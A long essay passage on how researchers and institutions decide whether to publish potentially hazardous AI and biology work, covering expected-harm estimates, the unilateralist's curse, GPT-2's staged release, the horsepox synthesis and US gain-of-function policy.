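The same commenter thought researchers were too quick to hide work that is merely close to something dangerous. The steps that would make it dangerous often look obvious only in hindsight. For example, decades passed between the earliest papers on neural networks and the development of backpropagation, the standard method of training them. The chance that someone takes the remaining steps grows with the number of people working on the topic, so the commenter suggested publishing such work without advertising it, perhaps under a pseudonym.

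Other commenters objected that software that compares writing styles could unmask the author, and that the discovery would attract more attention than an ordinary paper. Obscure papers may also do little good, since most of their few readers probably know the author already and could have received a private copy. But a person judging a single case can at least consider these intermediate options. The commenter who proposed them also wanted one fixed step, talking to a few senior colleagues before deciding.

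### Waiting for someone else to publish

The 2023 forum post *I Would Have Solved Alignment* complained that AI safety researchers had become so afraid of speeding up AI that they were withholding even safety work. A reply, apparently by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, defended case-by-case judgement. Byrnes publishes some of his ideas and withholds others. He finds this "super annoying and stressful" and expects never to know whether he decided correctly, but he considers it much better than a blanket policy.

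The post's author answered that most people would do more good if they stopped worrying about speeding up AI and thought only about how to reduce the risk. This is also a blanket policy, but one that favours openness. Byrnes objected that some actions speed up AI a lot for a tiny safety benefit, while others speed it up only slightly for a large one, and that people can't tell them apart if they have decided not to think about speeding up AI.

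Byrnes is right that a blanket policy ignores information. But people can use that information badly, and a rule that gives the right answer in 85 cases out of 100 is better than a careful judge who gets 80 right. Byrnes offers no evidence about how often his decisions are correct, and he says he can't get any.

He does have a rule of thumb. When he thinks of an idea that would be important if true, and that developers would have to discover on the way to AGI, he keeps it to himself. If the idea is right, somebody else will publish it sooner or later, and he can then discuss it freely. Until then he can keep working on it in private.

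Byrnes argues that if an idea will come out anyway, he can wait to publish it, because the field will not lose it for good. People usually treat the same fact as a reason to publish. Whether waiting is better depends on what else developers lack. Suppose other people will find the combination of X and Y in two years. If it is the last thing developers need, publishing it now could bring AGI two years closer. If they also need computers that will take five years to build, publishing now hardly changes the date of AGI and gives safety researchers two more years to study the combination. Waiting also means that readers can't correct Byrnes if the idea is wrong.

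This rule of thumb is a small norm because it settles a class of disclosures in advance, so even a committed defender of case-by-case judgement seems to find some norms useful.

### Estimating the expected harm

To decide about X and Y, the researcher needs to estimate how much harm publishing them would do. She can multiply the probability that the combination works by the damage if it does, and then by the share of that damage that would not have happened anyway. Suppose she puts the probability at 5% and the damage at 100 units. She puts the share at 10%, because she thinks another laboratory will very probably publish the same idea soon. The expected harm is

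0.05 × 100 × 0.10 = 0.5.

If publishing would do 2 units of good, she should publish. If she then learns that nobody else is working on anything similar, she might raise the share to 80%. The expected harm would then be 4, so she should keep the idea to herself. She should publish only if the share is below 40%.

All of these inputs are guesses, but she can improve some of them. She could look up how often similar combinations have worked, or run a small private experiment. To estimate the share of the damage, she could ask the questions that *we summarized the top info hazard articles*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends: how much specialised knowledge the idea requires, how counterintuitive it is, and what incentives other people have to develop and share it. X and Y are both well known and a successful combination would be valuable, so somebody else will probably try combining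 them. The damage itself is much harder to estimate, and she has no good evidence for choosing 100 units over 1,000.

The errors in the three numbers multiply. If each number could be three times too high or too low, the true expected harm could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 13.5, so she can't tell from the calculation whether to publish. The calculation is more useful in easy cases. If it gave an expected harm of 0.01 for publishing only her predicted date, the true figure could be up to 27 times that, or 0.27, and a benefit of 1 would still justify publishing the date.

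She also has to ask how much of the benefit would have happened anyway. Suppose the combination would do 20 units of good in total. If publication adds 10% of both the harm and the good, it adds 0.5 units of harm and 2 of good, as before. If she raises both shares to 80%, it adds 4 units of harm but 16 of good, and she should publish after all. Learning that nobody else has the idea is a reason for silence only if it raises her estimate of the added harm by more than her estimate of the added good.

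People also disagree about what belongs in the share. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, count the chance that people who would misuse an idea will discover it themselves. They exclude the chance that another research group will publish it because, they argue, researchers should ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". If the researcher chose 10% only because another laboratory might publish, she would have to raise it to 100%, and the expected harm would then be 5, more than the benefit of 2. Excluding that chance makes sense if other laboratories would follow her example or are reasoning as she is, but if they will publish whatever she does, her silence won't prevent any of the harm.

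When other people already have a dangerous idea, or soon will, the forum post recommends controlling what people do with it. For example, governments can restrict who builds nuclear weapons even though they can't make everyone forget how the weapons work.

### Comparing safety gains with capability gains

Another commenter on Kosoy's post proposed a rule for results that help both safety and capabilities. Researchers would publish such a result only if its ratio of safety to capability progress is better than the ratio for all future research. The proposal treats each kind of progress as a quantity and assumes that AI becomes dangerous once capabilities reach some unknown level, by which time safety research needs to have got far enough.

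Let *T* be the capability progress still needed to reach the dangerous level, and suppose the field produces *r* units of safety progress for each unit of capability progress. When capabilities reach the dangerous level, the field will have added *rT* units of safety. Now somebody publishes a result that adds *a* units of safety and *c* units of capability. The field has only *T* − *c* units of capability progress left to make, so the total safety progress is

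*a* + *r*(*T* − *c*) = *rT* + (*a* − *rc*).

The result helps if *a* is greater than *rc*, that is, if *a*/*c* is greater than *r*. Nobody has to know *T* to judge this, because the result changes the total by the same amount whatever *T* is.

If the field produces 1 unit of safety for every 10 units of capability, a result that adds 3 units of safety and 10 of capability is worth publishing, even though it brings dangerous AI closer, because the field would otherwise have produced only 1 unit of safety while adding the same 10 units of capability. A result that adds half a unit of safety and 10 of capability is not worth publishing. An average result makes no difference, because it only makes everything happen sooner.

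Kosoy replied with a counterexample. Suppose you produce one result a year. Your results usually have a far better ratio than everyone else's, but this year's is only slightly better. The rule seems to recommend publishing it, even though you would do better to keep it to yourself.

Suppose the rest of the world produces 10 units of safety and 100 of capability each year, a ratio of 0.1, and you usually add 10 of each. The world's total is then 20 units of safety and 110 of capability a year, a ratio of about 0.18. This year's result would add 1.2 units of safety and 10 of capability, so its ratio is 0.12, which is better than the rest of the world's but worse than the total's. Publishing it would bring the dangerous level of capability about 33 days closer. In 33 days, you and everyone else would have produced about 1.8 units of safety, so publishing would lose about 0.6 units overall.

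Including your own future work in the comparison fixes this, as Kosoy noted, but it makes the rule partly circular. The ratio for future research depends on which of your future results you will publish, and that depends on the rule.

Kosoy's second objection was that if the field's progress is unpredictable but heading for failure on average, an average result does harm, because it uses up time in which the field might have got lucky. A pessimist should therefore publish only results that are clearly better than average.

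The rule is a useful correction to the idea that any gain in capabilities is a reason for secrecy. But applying it requires measuring safety progress, and there is no agreed way to do that. It also doesn't help much with AI strategy. An essay that urges a government to beat its rivals to AGI contains no capability research, so its direct contribution to *c* is zero and the rule permits it if it has any safety value. The harm would come from the government's reaction, which somebody would have to estimate separately.

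### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

If the main danger is deliberate misuse, the decision to publish depends on whether an idea helps attackers more than it helps the people trying to stop them. Shevlane and Dafoe start with what attackers would gain. An attacker gains little from reading an idea they would have discovered alone, or one they can't understand or apply. Publication therefore gives the most help to attackers who can use the idea but wouldn't have thought of it themselves.

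For X and Y, the equivalent of an attacker is a careless AI company. The best laboratories might find the combination themselves, and a hobbyist couldn't afford to train the model, so the companies just behind the leaders would gain the most. Bostrom's argument about close races also concerns these companies.

Defenders benefit if publication warns them of something they didn't know or helps them find a solution. But a solution has to exist, and people have to be able to adopt it. Fields differ most in these two respects, as Shevlane and Dafoe's examples show.

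| Published knowledge | Possible defence | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a computer program | A patch, often ready within weeks | Small, because many programs update automatically |
| A way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Replacing the master-key system | Somebody has to change the locks in every building |
| How to make a new virus | A vaccine | Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine |
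| How to enrich uranium | Bunkers | Bunkers give little protection, and the design of a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better one |
| How to imitate a person's voice with AI | Not trusting voices on the telephone | People rely on voices to identify each other |

Computer security researchers usually tell the software's maker about a flaw before they tell the public. AI researchers borrowed this practice and the arguments for it. Shevlane and Dafoe think the arguments are weaker in AI because AI systems often exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. They exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which is also useful and can't be removed with a software update.

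Better detection has limits as a defence. Attackers can train a system to evade a detector. After a detector for Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, had removed the articles it could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to catch. A detector for fake voices might have to monitor everybody's calls. Publishing an idea also helps less when the defender is a company as large as Facebook, because its own researchers may already have had it.

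Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their paper covers only harm from misuse, and they say the general benefits of science could still justify publishing in some of those cases.

Some AI strategy work is more like the voice example than like a software flaw. A report on how a president could use AI to seize power describes weaknesses in laws and institutions. Laws and institutions take years to change, so a warning about their weaknesses is most useful early.

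### GPT-2 as a test

The best-known test of case-by-case judgement is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Given two sentences about unicorns in the Andes, it wrote a coherent nine-paragraph news article. Although machine learning researchers generally expected each other to share their advances, OpenAI released only a small version, with 117 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse or to impersonate others. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) reports that in May OpenAI released a version about three times as large and announced that it would share two still larger ones with selected partners working on countermeasures.

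Some researchers applauded OpenAI's decision, while others accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, or suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019), Whittlestone and Ovadya trace such disagreements to different beliefs about how dangerous the research is, whether withholding it works, and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. So someone could think GPT-2 was harmless and still support OpenAI's decision as practice for later models.

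In August, two master's students at Brown University published a replica of GPT-2, trained with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They wanted to show that withholding the model didn't work, since a malicious actor could also replicate it. Connor Leahy, whom Crootof calls a "curious hacker", also replicated the full model and planned to release it, but decided not to, to help establish responsible norms.

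The students proved that OpenAI could not keep such a model scarce for long, but the delay may still have been useful. As Shevlane and Dafoe point out, people often consider only the most capable wrongdoers, and a typical spammer in 2019 had neither the students' skills nor their computing power. The students also worked from OpenAI's published paper, and withholding a model while publishing its method mainly stops people who can't rebuild it.

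OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. No obvious flood of fake news followed, although machine-written spam is hard to recognise. So GPT-2 itself was probably not very dangerous, and the critics who said so were mostly right. Delaying the release also did fairly little harm, since most researchers had to wait only nine months for the full model.

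OpenAI's predictions fit later models better, since those did make cheap, convincing fake text widely available. One objection to its caution in 2019 was that propagandists would find GPT-2 useless because its output was hard to direct. Grover and another new model soon reduced that problem by letting users specify details such as an article's title. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that reviewers should judge both a paper and the family of methods it is likely to lead to. This would have helped with GPT-2, but almost any advance in AI belongs to a family that could eventually do something dangerous, so a reviewer who always looked that far ahead might never approve anything.

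The decision also influenced other companies. AI21 Labs, a start-up, released a text generator with 345 million parameters on the grounds that this size matched the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. It treated a judgement about one model as a rule for similar ones.

### How AI companies review their research

Several AI organisations have said they decide case by case what to publish. Google said in 2019 that it generally shares its research but first reviews the risk of abuse, and that each review is "content specific". According to Whittlestone and Ovadya, Google's reviewers consider how large the benefits and risks are, how unusual the work is, and whether anything could reduce the harm. EleutherAI, a group known for releasing open models, said it had never had a policy of publishing everything and had always tried to weigh the pros and cons of each release.

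In an earlier statement, Anthropic similarly said that it considered no area of research automatically safe to publish, so it judged each release separately, weighing the expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up AI capabilities. It had a formal review procedure for difficult cases. Anthropic has also said that it generally doesn't publish research on making models more capable, so it seems to combine a general rule against publishing that research with case-by-case review of the rest.

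This is a sensible description of how to decide, and it resembles the ratio rule. But outsiders can't tell how often the procedure blocks a paper, who takes part, or what happens when the safe choice is also the profitable one.

Commercial motives have become more important since then. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and how the company trained it, citing both competition and safety. For GPT-2, OpenAI had named the misuses it feared and released larger versions in stages. Readers of the GPT-4 report couldn't tell how much of the secrecy was for safety.

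Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began to restrict what their staff could publish around 2022, as they turned their research into products. An anonymous former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look rather than whether it was right. The former employee also said the process affected which projects people were willing to take on. If so, a count of blocked papers would understate its effect, because it would miss research that people never started.

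This is one person's account, but it is consistent with the reports about DeepMind's embargo and its objections to unflattering comparisons. On this evidence, the large companies judge papers individually, but partly by criteria unrelated to public safety. An argument for case-by-case judgement that assumes a well-meaning judge may not apply to them.

### Bias, inconsistency and missing feedback

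Well-meaning people also misjudge cases. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that AI safety researchers are biased towards silence because they fear making things worse more than they value making them better, and feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they allow. Fear also makes them doubt uncertain benefits while believing in equally uncertain harms. A researcher might dismiss the hope that her paper will win respect for safety research, yet take seriously the worry that it will bring AGI a week closer.

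Other people are biased towards publishing, because papers bring them jobs and funding. The expected-harm calculation doesn't protect against either bias. A researcher who wants to publish X and Y can persuade herself that the share of the damage is 10%, and one who is frightened can settle on 80%. Crootof therefore wants people to agree on principles before they know which answer would suit them. She also wants researchers to explain their reasons for withholding work, so that others can criticise weak ones. That would restrain a company that exaggerates a danger, though Alice couldn't explain hers.

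Separate judgements are also inconsistent. Two honest reviewers with the same paper could choose 10% and 80%, and the author might not know which reviewer she would get. Inconsistency can also defeat secrecy, since withholding material achieves little if somebody else releases it. A commenter on Kosoy's post suspected that part of the hydrogen bomb's design got into a students' encyclopedia this way, because officials in different parts of the government remembered different things as secret. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, a post about how people in the effective altruism movement discuss biological risks, suggests a manual on information hazards. Its author would accept one that leaned towards caution if it gave clearer guidance.

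Few researchers know enough to judge these cases well. The researcher understands X and Y, but she may know little about how quickly AI companies copy each other or how governments respond to warnings. Crootof lists ten factors to consider, including who might be harmed, whether the harm is reversible, and whether the victims would ever find out what caused it. She also asks whether researchers, their institutions, an independent board or a government should weigh these factors. One commenter on Kosoy's post, who had been making such decisions about their own posts, admitted, "I've just been winging it", and wanted guidance and resources.

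People usually improve their judgement by finding out when they were wrong. Weather forecasters, for example, learn the next day whether it rained. But if the researcher withholds X and Y and nothing bad happens, she can't tell whether she prevented a disaster or wasted a good idea. If she publishes and a dangerous system appears three years later, she may never know whether her paper contributed.

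She could still learn something by writing down her estimates when she makes the decision. Suppose she withholds X and Y because she expects nobody else to find them for two years, and another laboratory publishes the combination after three months. She would learn that it worked and that she had overestimated how long her silence would keep it secret. If fifty researchers kept such records and later pooled them, the field could find out how often withheld ideas turn out right and how soon other people publish them. The records would show far less about the damage, which is what researchers are least able to estimate.

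## When shared rules do better than separate decisions

Records like these would help each researcher make fewer mistakes. They would help less when several people have the same idea, because it stays private only if all of them keep quiet. Suppose ten people have separately thought of combining X and Y, and publishing the combination would do more harm than good. If each person has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the probability that all ten stay silent is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the idea is published 65% of the time. If better records halved everyone's error rate, it would still be published 40% of the time.

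Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Nobody in the example is selfish or reckless, and each of the ten people is right nine times out of ten. The problem arises because the most optimistic of them decides for everyone.

### How the curse works

In their model, *N* people each consider an action whose true value to the world is *V*, which is negative if the action is harmful. Nobody knows *V*. Each person forms an estimate, equal to *V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is smaller than *x*. One person wrongly goes ahead with a harmful action with probability

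*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*),

and the probability that at least one of the *N* people does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the action's true value is −1. One person acting alone would go ahead 16% of the time. The probability that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% in a group of four and 82% in a group of ten.

Auctions have the same structure. Each bidder guesses what an item is worth and the highest guess wins, so the winner may well have paid too much. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from this "winner's curse".

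In the model, the ideas released because of the curse are mostly moderately harmful. If an idea's true value is −3, a group of ten releases it only 1.3% of the time, because hardly anyone makes an error that big. But this result depends on people judging terrible ideas as accurately as mildly bad ones. The researcher couldn't say whether the damage from X and Y would be 100 units or 1,000. If errors are three times larger for the worse idea, the group releases it 82% of the time, as often as the milder one, and it does three times the harm.

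One careful person can't reduce this risk much. If the researcher resolves never to publish X and Y, the chance that at least one of the other nine will release them is still 61%, down from 65%. Her restraint helps far more if the others show it too, so she has reason to want a shared rule even if she trusts her own judgement.

### Vetoes and votes

The same arithmetic makes publication less likely when any one person can stop it. Suppose publishing would be beneficial, but any of ten people can veto it and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is about 65%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can defeat most resolutions. An author who drops a draft whenever one reader is worried gives every reader a veto.

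If six of the ten have to agree before anyone publishes, both kinds of mistake become rare. A harmful idea is published only if at least six people are wrong, which happens about 0.015% of the time. A beneficial idea stays private if at least five are wrong, because five votes in favour are not enough. That happens about 0.16% of the time, so this rule is roughly eleven times more likely to block a beneficial idea than to release a harmful one.

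The vote works only if all ten people take part and obey the result. If one of them publishes whenever he thinks it wise, the harmful idea gets out about 10% of the time, even if the other nine obey the vote. The ten also have to know about each other, but the researcher doesn't know who else has thought of X and Y.

### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for cases where several people who care about the common good could each take an action or spoil it. Each person should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. Their paper describes three ways to do this.

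The obvious remedy is for people to share their evidence and talk until they agree, but this may require telling people the dangerous idea, and well-informed people often still disagree.

They can also adjust their own estimates without talking to anyone. A sensible bidder offers less than she thinks an item is worth, because she will win mainly when she has guessed too high. Likewise, the researcher should ask how good publication would look if she were the only one of the ten in favour. She should then trust her evidence less, because it would be the most favourable that anyone had. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the adjustment for a case where actions are as likely to be harmful as beneficial and errors are about as large as the real differences between actions. Someone deciding alone should act if her estimate is above zero. With two people, each should require an estimate above 0.54,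 and with four, above 1, which is the size of a typical error.

Those thresholds assume that half of all actions are harmful. If most writing on AI strategy does good, as defenders of openness believe, an author can assume a lower chance of harm and require less evidence before publishing. The curse is therefore compatible with a presumption of openness, but it gives authors reason to be more cautious than if they alone could publish the idea. The adjustment is largest for kinds of idea that often do harm.

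The third remedy lets people keep their opinions and changes only who acts on them. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for it is "comply in action, defy in thought." The group could hold a majority vote, or follow an existing law or custom. Each person could also imagine how a vote would go and act on the imagined result, which requires no communication. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards publication. In the example, this rule would cut the chance of releasing the harmful idea from 65% to 10%. But it depends entirely on one person's judgement, and Bostrom and colleagues don't expect anyone to adopt it.

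A rule close to the earlier norm of asking three people first may be more practical. Suppose each of the ten authors consults three readers of her own and publishes only if she and at least two of them are in favour. At least two of the three readers will wrongly approve a harmful idea 2.8% of the time, so each author releases one with probability 0.1 × 0.028, or 0.28%. Across all ten authors, the chance is about 2.8%. The authors don't have to find one another, but up to thirty more people learn the idea.

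### When people make the same mistakes

These figures hold only if people make their mistakes independently. In practice, researchers read the same essays and talk to the same colleagues, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The last column of the table shows the results if everyone involved reaches the same verdict half the time, and that shared verdict is wrong in one case out of ten.

| Who decides | Harmful idea gets out | Beneficial idea stays private | Harmful idea gets out if half of verdicts are shared |
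|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten can publish | 65% | Almost never | 38% |
| All ten must agree | Almost never | 65% | 5% |
| Six of ten must agree | 0.015% | 0.16% | 5% |
| One person decides for all ten | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Each author needs two of her own three readers | 2.8% | Almost never | 6.4% |

When people make the same mistakes, the unilateralist's curse is milder, because ten people who think alike act more like one person. Shared mistakes also make a vote more than 300 times as likely to release the harmful idea. Voting is still much better than letting anyone publish, but it doesn't help when nobody sees the danger. For example, the 2017 transformer paper would probably have passed any vote.

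This is a reason to choose readers who are likely to disagree. An economist and a former regulator might judge the technical idea less well than the researcher's close colleagues, but they would make different mistakes.

### Publication cannot be undone

Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is milder when people can reverse what one person did. Publishing is harder to reverse than staying silent, because an author who withholds an idea can still publish it later, but she can't make readers forget a post by deleting it.

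The difference grows over time. Suppose the ten people reconsider X and Y each year and decide afresh. The chance that someone has released the harmful idea rises from 65% after one year to 88% after two. If the idea is beneficial and anyone can veto it, the chance that it is still wrongly kept private falls from 65% to 42%. Real people remember last year's reasons, so both changes would be smaller.

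In 1939 Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and resolved to tell no one. Because he had stayed silent, he could still change his mind when war broke out. Fearing that Germany was working on a bomb, he told colleagues in Britain. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, but he could not take back what he had told them. Bostrom and colleagues say he triggered the British bomb project, which gives him too much credit, since Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls made the case for a bomb separately in 1940. Their work strengthens the example, because it means Rotblat's continued silence would have protected very little.

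The asymmetry is large for technical insights but small for urgent warnings, which lose their value if they come too late.

### The objection from brave dissenters

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions in Vietnam, although most people with access presumably thought that doing so was wrong. If he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case as an objection to their own argument and concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up this concession and argues that people acting without permission have mostly done good.

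Bostrom and colleagues offer several replies. People may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, such as that of the landowner who brought rabbits to Australia in 1859. Ellsberg could also have imagined a wider vote that included the citizens from whom the government was hiding the papers. This second reply is useful but easy to misuse, because someone who wants to publish can usually imagine a group of voters who would approve.

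Their third reply is that other pressures may already hold people back, and the curse may have partly offset them. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (Freitas-Groff, 2017) suggests that people may instinctively conform to about the right degree, so adding a deliberate principle of conformity would go too far. This could well apply to AI safety researchers, if they are as frightened of speeding up AI as some of them say. Suppose each of the ten would publish a harmful idea only 2% of the time and a beneficial one only 30% of the time. Each is far too cautious individually, but at least one of them would publish the harmful idea 18% of the time and the beneficial one 97% of the time, which is much better than people with 10% error rates manage without a vote.

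Before adopting a rule against acting alone, a group needs to know how cautious its members already are. Nobody has measured this for AI strategy. Companies with products to sell are probably less cautious than people who post their worries on forums.

### Horsepox

People most often illustrate the curse with horsepox, a virus that no longer exists in nature. In 2017 news broke that David Evans, a Canadian virologist, and his colleagues had made it from scratch with DNA they ordered by mail. They spent $100,000, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Horsepox doesn't threaten people, but it is closely related to variola, the virus that causes smallpox, and nobody had synthesised a member of that group before. The journal *PLOS One* published the work in January 2018, reportedly after two other journals had turned it down.

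*Policy Case Study Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2018) lists the team's three reasons for synthesizing the virus: to show that it could be done, to develop a virus that attacks cancer cells, and to produce a possible smallpox vaccine. Critics worried that someone could use the published methods to recreate smallpox. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) describes the techniques as directly applicable to variola, the smallpox virus, because the two viruses are so similar.

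Others thought the added danger was limited. *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, by DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, concluded that such experiments would remain technically difficult enough, even after publication, to stop some kinds of wrongdoer. Nautilus' *The Case for More Pox Research* defended the search for a better vaccine. But Koblentz's *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* found the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case weaker, which, if he is right, made even a modest risk hard to justify.

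In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asked whether synthesising the virus was a case of the unilateralist's curse, and imagined one scientist in a hundred pursuing research that everyone ought to leave alone. Even if a hundred laboratories have excellent judgement, and each, deciding independently, would wrongly go ahead only 1% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

But horsepox fits the model imperfectly. The model assumes that other laboratories considered the experiment and decided against it, but nobody knows how many did, and some may have lacked money or interest. It also assumes that everyone was acting for the common good, whereas Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a company that hoped to develop the vaccine, paid for the work. A principle of conformity among well-meaning scientists would not restrain a company that expected to profit. Finally, the model describes the release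 of an idea whose true value is negative, and whether that was the case for horsepox is still disputed.

The decision to publish is a closer fit than the decision to do the experiment, because the team needed only one journal to accept the paper. If three journals each wrongly accept a dangerous paper 10% of the time, an author who tries all three succeeds 27% of the time. Journals could avoid this by agreeing to jointly review any paper that one of them has rejected as dangerous before another accepts it. In this case, though, the earlier rejections may have had nothing to do with danger, and *PLOS One* had its own committee review the risks before publishing.

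In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (Koblentz, 2020) complained that hardly anyone noticed. The first publication seems to have made the second less shocking. People who judge each case separately can easily overlook this effect, because it appears only in how others judge later cases.

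### Whether an essay on AI strategy is like horsepox

Combining X and Y is a lot like the horsepox case. Several groups could find the combination, only one has to release it, a success would show everyone else that it works, and nobody could withdraw it once it was out. The main difference is that the researcher has only a guess, while the horsepox paper described a method its authors had already carried out.

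Most essays on AI strategy differ from a recipe for something dangerous, which still works however well someone argues against it. A false claim that a rival is about to build superintelligence does harm because people believe it, so a good rebuttal can undo some of that harm. Thousands of people could also write a strategy essay, since it doesn't require a laboratory. Having so many possible authors makes the unilateralist's curse stronger, but it also makes silence less useful. If a thousand people each have a 1% chance of publishing a familiar argument about arms races, somebody almost certainly will, and the rest achieve nothing by withholding it.

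The curse therefore matters most for ideas that perhaps five to fifty people have had. If fewer people have had the idea, they may be able to agree on what to do by talking to each other. If many more have had it, secrecy will probably fail unless a law or a strong profession-wide custom supports it. A detailed account of one country's weakest defence against a coup could fall into this range because few people have studied the question, and a plotter would need to read it only once.

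### Rules and standards

A group that agrees to act together still has to decide what rule to follow. It could adopt a detailed list of what to withhold, or it could adopt a general instruction, such as "don't publish anything unreasonably dangerous", and appoint someone to interpret it.

Lawyers have long studied this choice. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, defines a rule as a law whose content lawmakers work out before people act, and a standard as one whose content a judge works out afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. A rule takes more work to write, because lawmakers have to study the subject first, but it saves each driver from guessing what is reasonable and each court from deciding it again. Rules are therefore worth the extra work when the same situation comes up often.

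Suppose a group needs 200 hours to write a rule about disclosures and one hour to apply it to each case, while a standard takes 20 hours to write and ten hours to apply. Over *n* cases, the rule takes 200 + *n* hours and the standard takes 20 + 10*n*, so the rule takes less time if there are more than 20 cases. The rule would take 500 hours for 300 timeline forecasts, compared with 3,020 for the standard, but 202 hours for two capability insights, compared with 40 for the standard.

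Mistakes can outweigh these savings. Suppose the rule gets one more case in ten wrong than individual review does, and each mistake does as much harm as wasting 100 hours. On average, the extra mistakes then do as much harm as wasting ten hours per case, while the rule saves only nine, so individual review does better however many cases there are.

A rule can be detailed, however. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats how detailed a law is as a separate question from when the detail is supplied. A rule about forecasts could distinguish between dates, general reasons and untested technical ideas. It would take longer to write than a ban on "sensitive forecasts", but it would lead to fewer mistakes.

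A shared rule suits timeline forecasts because people publish them constantly, the forecasts resemble one another, and a single mistake usually does limited harm. The rule against publishing untried combinations would probably be enough, and forecasters would not have to argue again about whether to publish, as people did in 2019.

Capability insights are rare and unlike one another, so by Kaplow's reasoning, a standard suits them better than a rule. But a court applies a standard after the event, when it can make a careless driver pay for the damage. Somebody has to apply the standard to a capability insight before publication, because afterwards is too late and nobody could pay for a catastrophe.

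A procedural norm can cover that step, because everyone with an insight has to know whom to ask, how many people must approve, and what happens if they disagree. A group can settle those questions once. The procedure addresses the unilateralist's curse because no one decides alone, and it doesn't require anyone to predict which insight will matter as much as the transformer did.

### How the United States oversees dangerous biology

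American policy on dangerous biological research has combined lists of experiments with individual review for more than a decade. Under the 2012 policy, a project needed special oversight if it used one of 15 named pathogens and toxins and could have one of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. In 2017 the government added guidance for officials to review individual projects likely to create dangerous new pandemic pathogens. A 2024 policy combined the two systems.

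The 2012 policy listed variola but not horsepox, a weakness that would have let a federally funded laboratory rebuild horsepox without triggering the policy. Evans was outside the policy anyway because he worked in Canada with company money. Epstein (2023), in *Private-Sector Research Could Pose a Pandemic Risk*, used the case to argue that privately funded research needed attention too.

Official evaluations in early 2023 found problems with both halves of the system. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the guidance didn't make clear how likely a dangerous result had to be before a proposal needed individual review. Two funding officials could therefore disagree about whether to refer the same proposal. The government's biosecurity advisory board recommended applying the seven effects to any pathogen, not just those on a short list.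 These evaluations examined the system's written rules and the few projects it had reviewed, and couldn't show whether it had prevented an accident or an attack.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous. The order also called for a new policy within 120 days. According to the University of Maine's *Research Compliance* page, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began to end some foreign projects and suspend the rest.

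The United States Government (2026) took more than 14 months to issue its new policy, which it released on 20 July 2026 and described as a shift from a "list-based" to a "risk-based" approach. The policy drops the list of pathogens but keeps a list of seven outcomes, including the re-creation of an extinct agent. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, traces most of the seven to a 2004 report. The policy bars federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes and that could have serious consequences for society. Those consequences could include an "information hazard", a term the policy does not define.

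Work that only might produce such an outcome goes to a single federal review body, which should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. A similar arrangement suits capability insights, with a fixed procedure that ends in a judgement about the individual case. Wain-Hobson, who has long campaigned against risky virology, welcomes the individual review because no list can anticipate everything. Having a single body also prevents an author from trying one reviewer after another.

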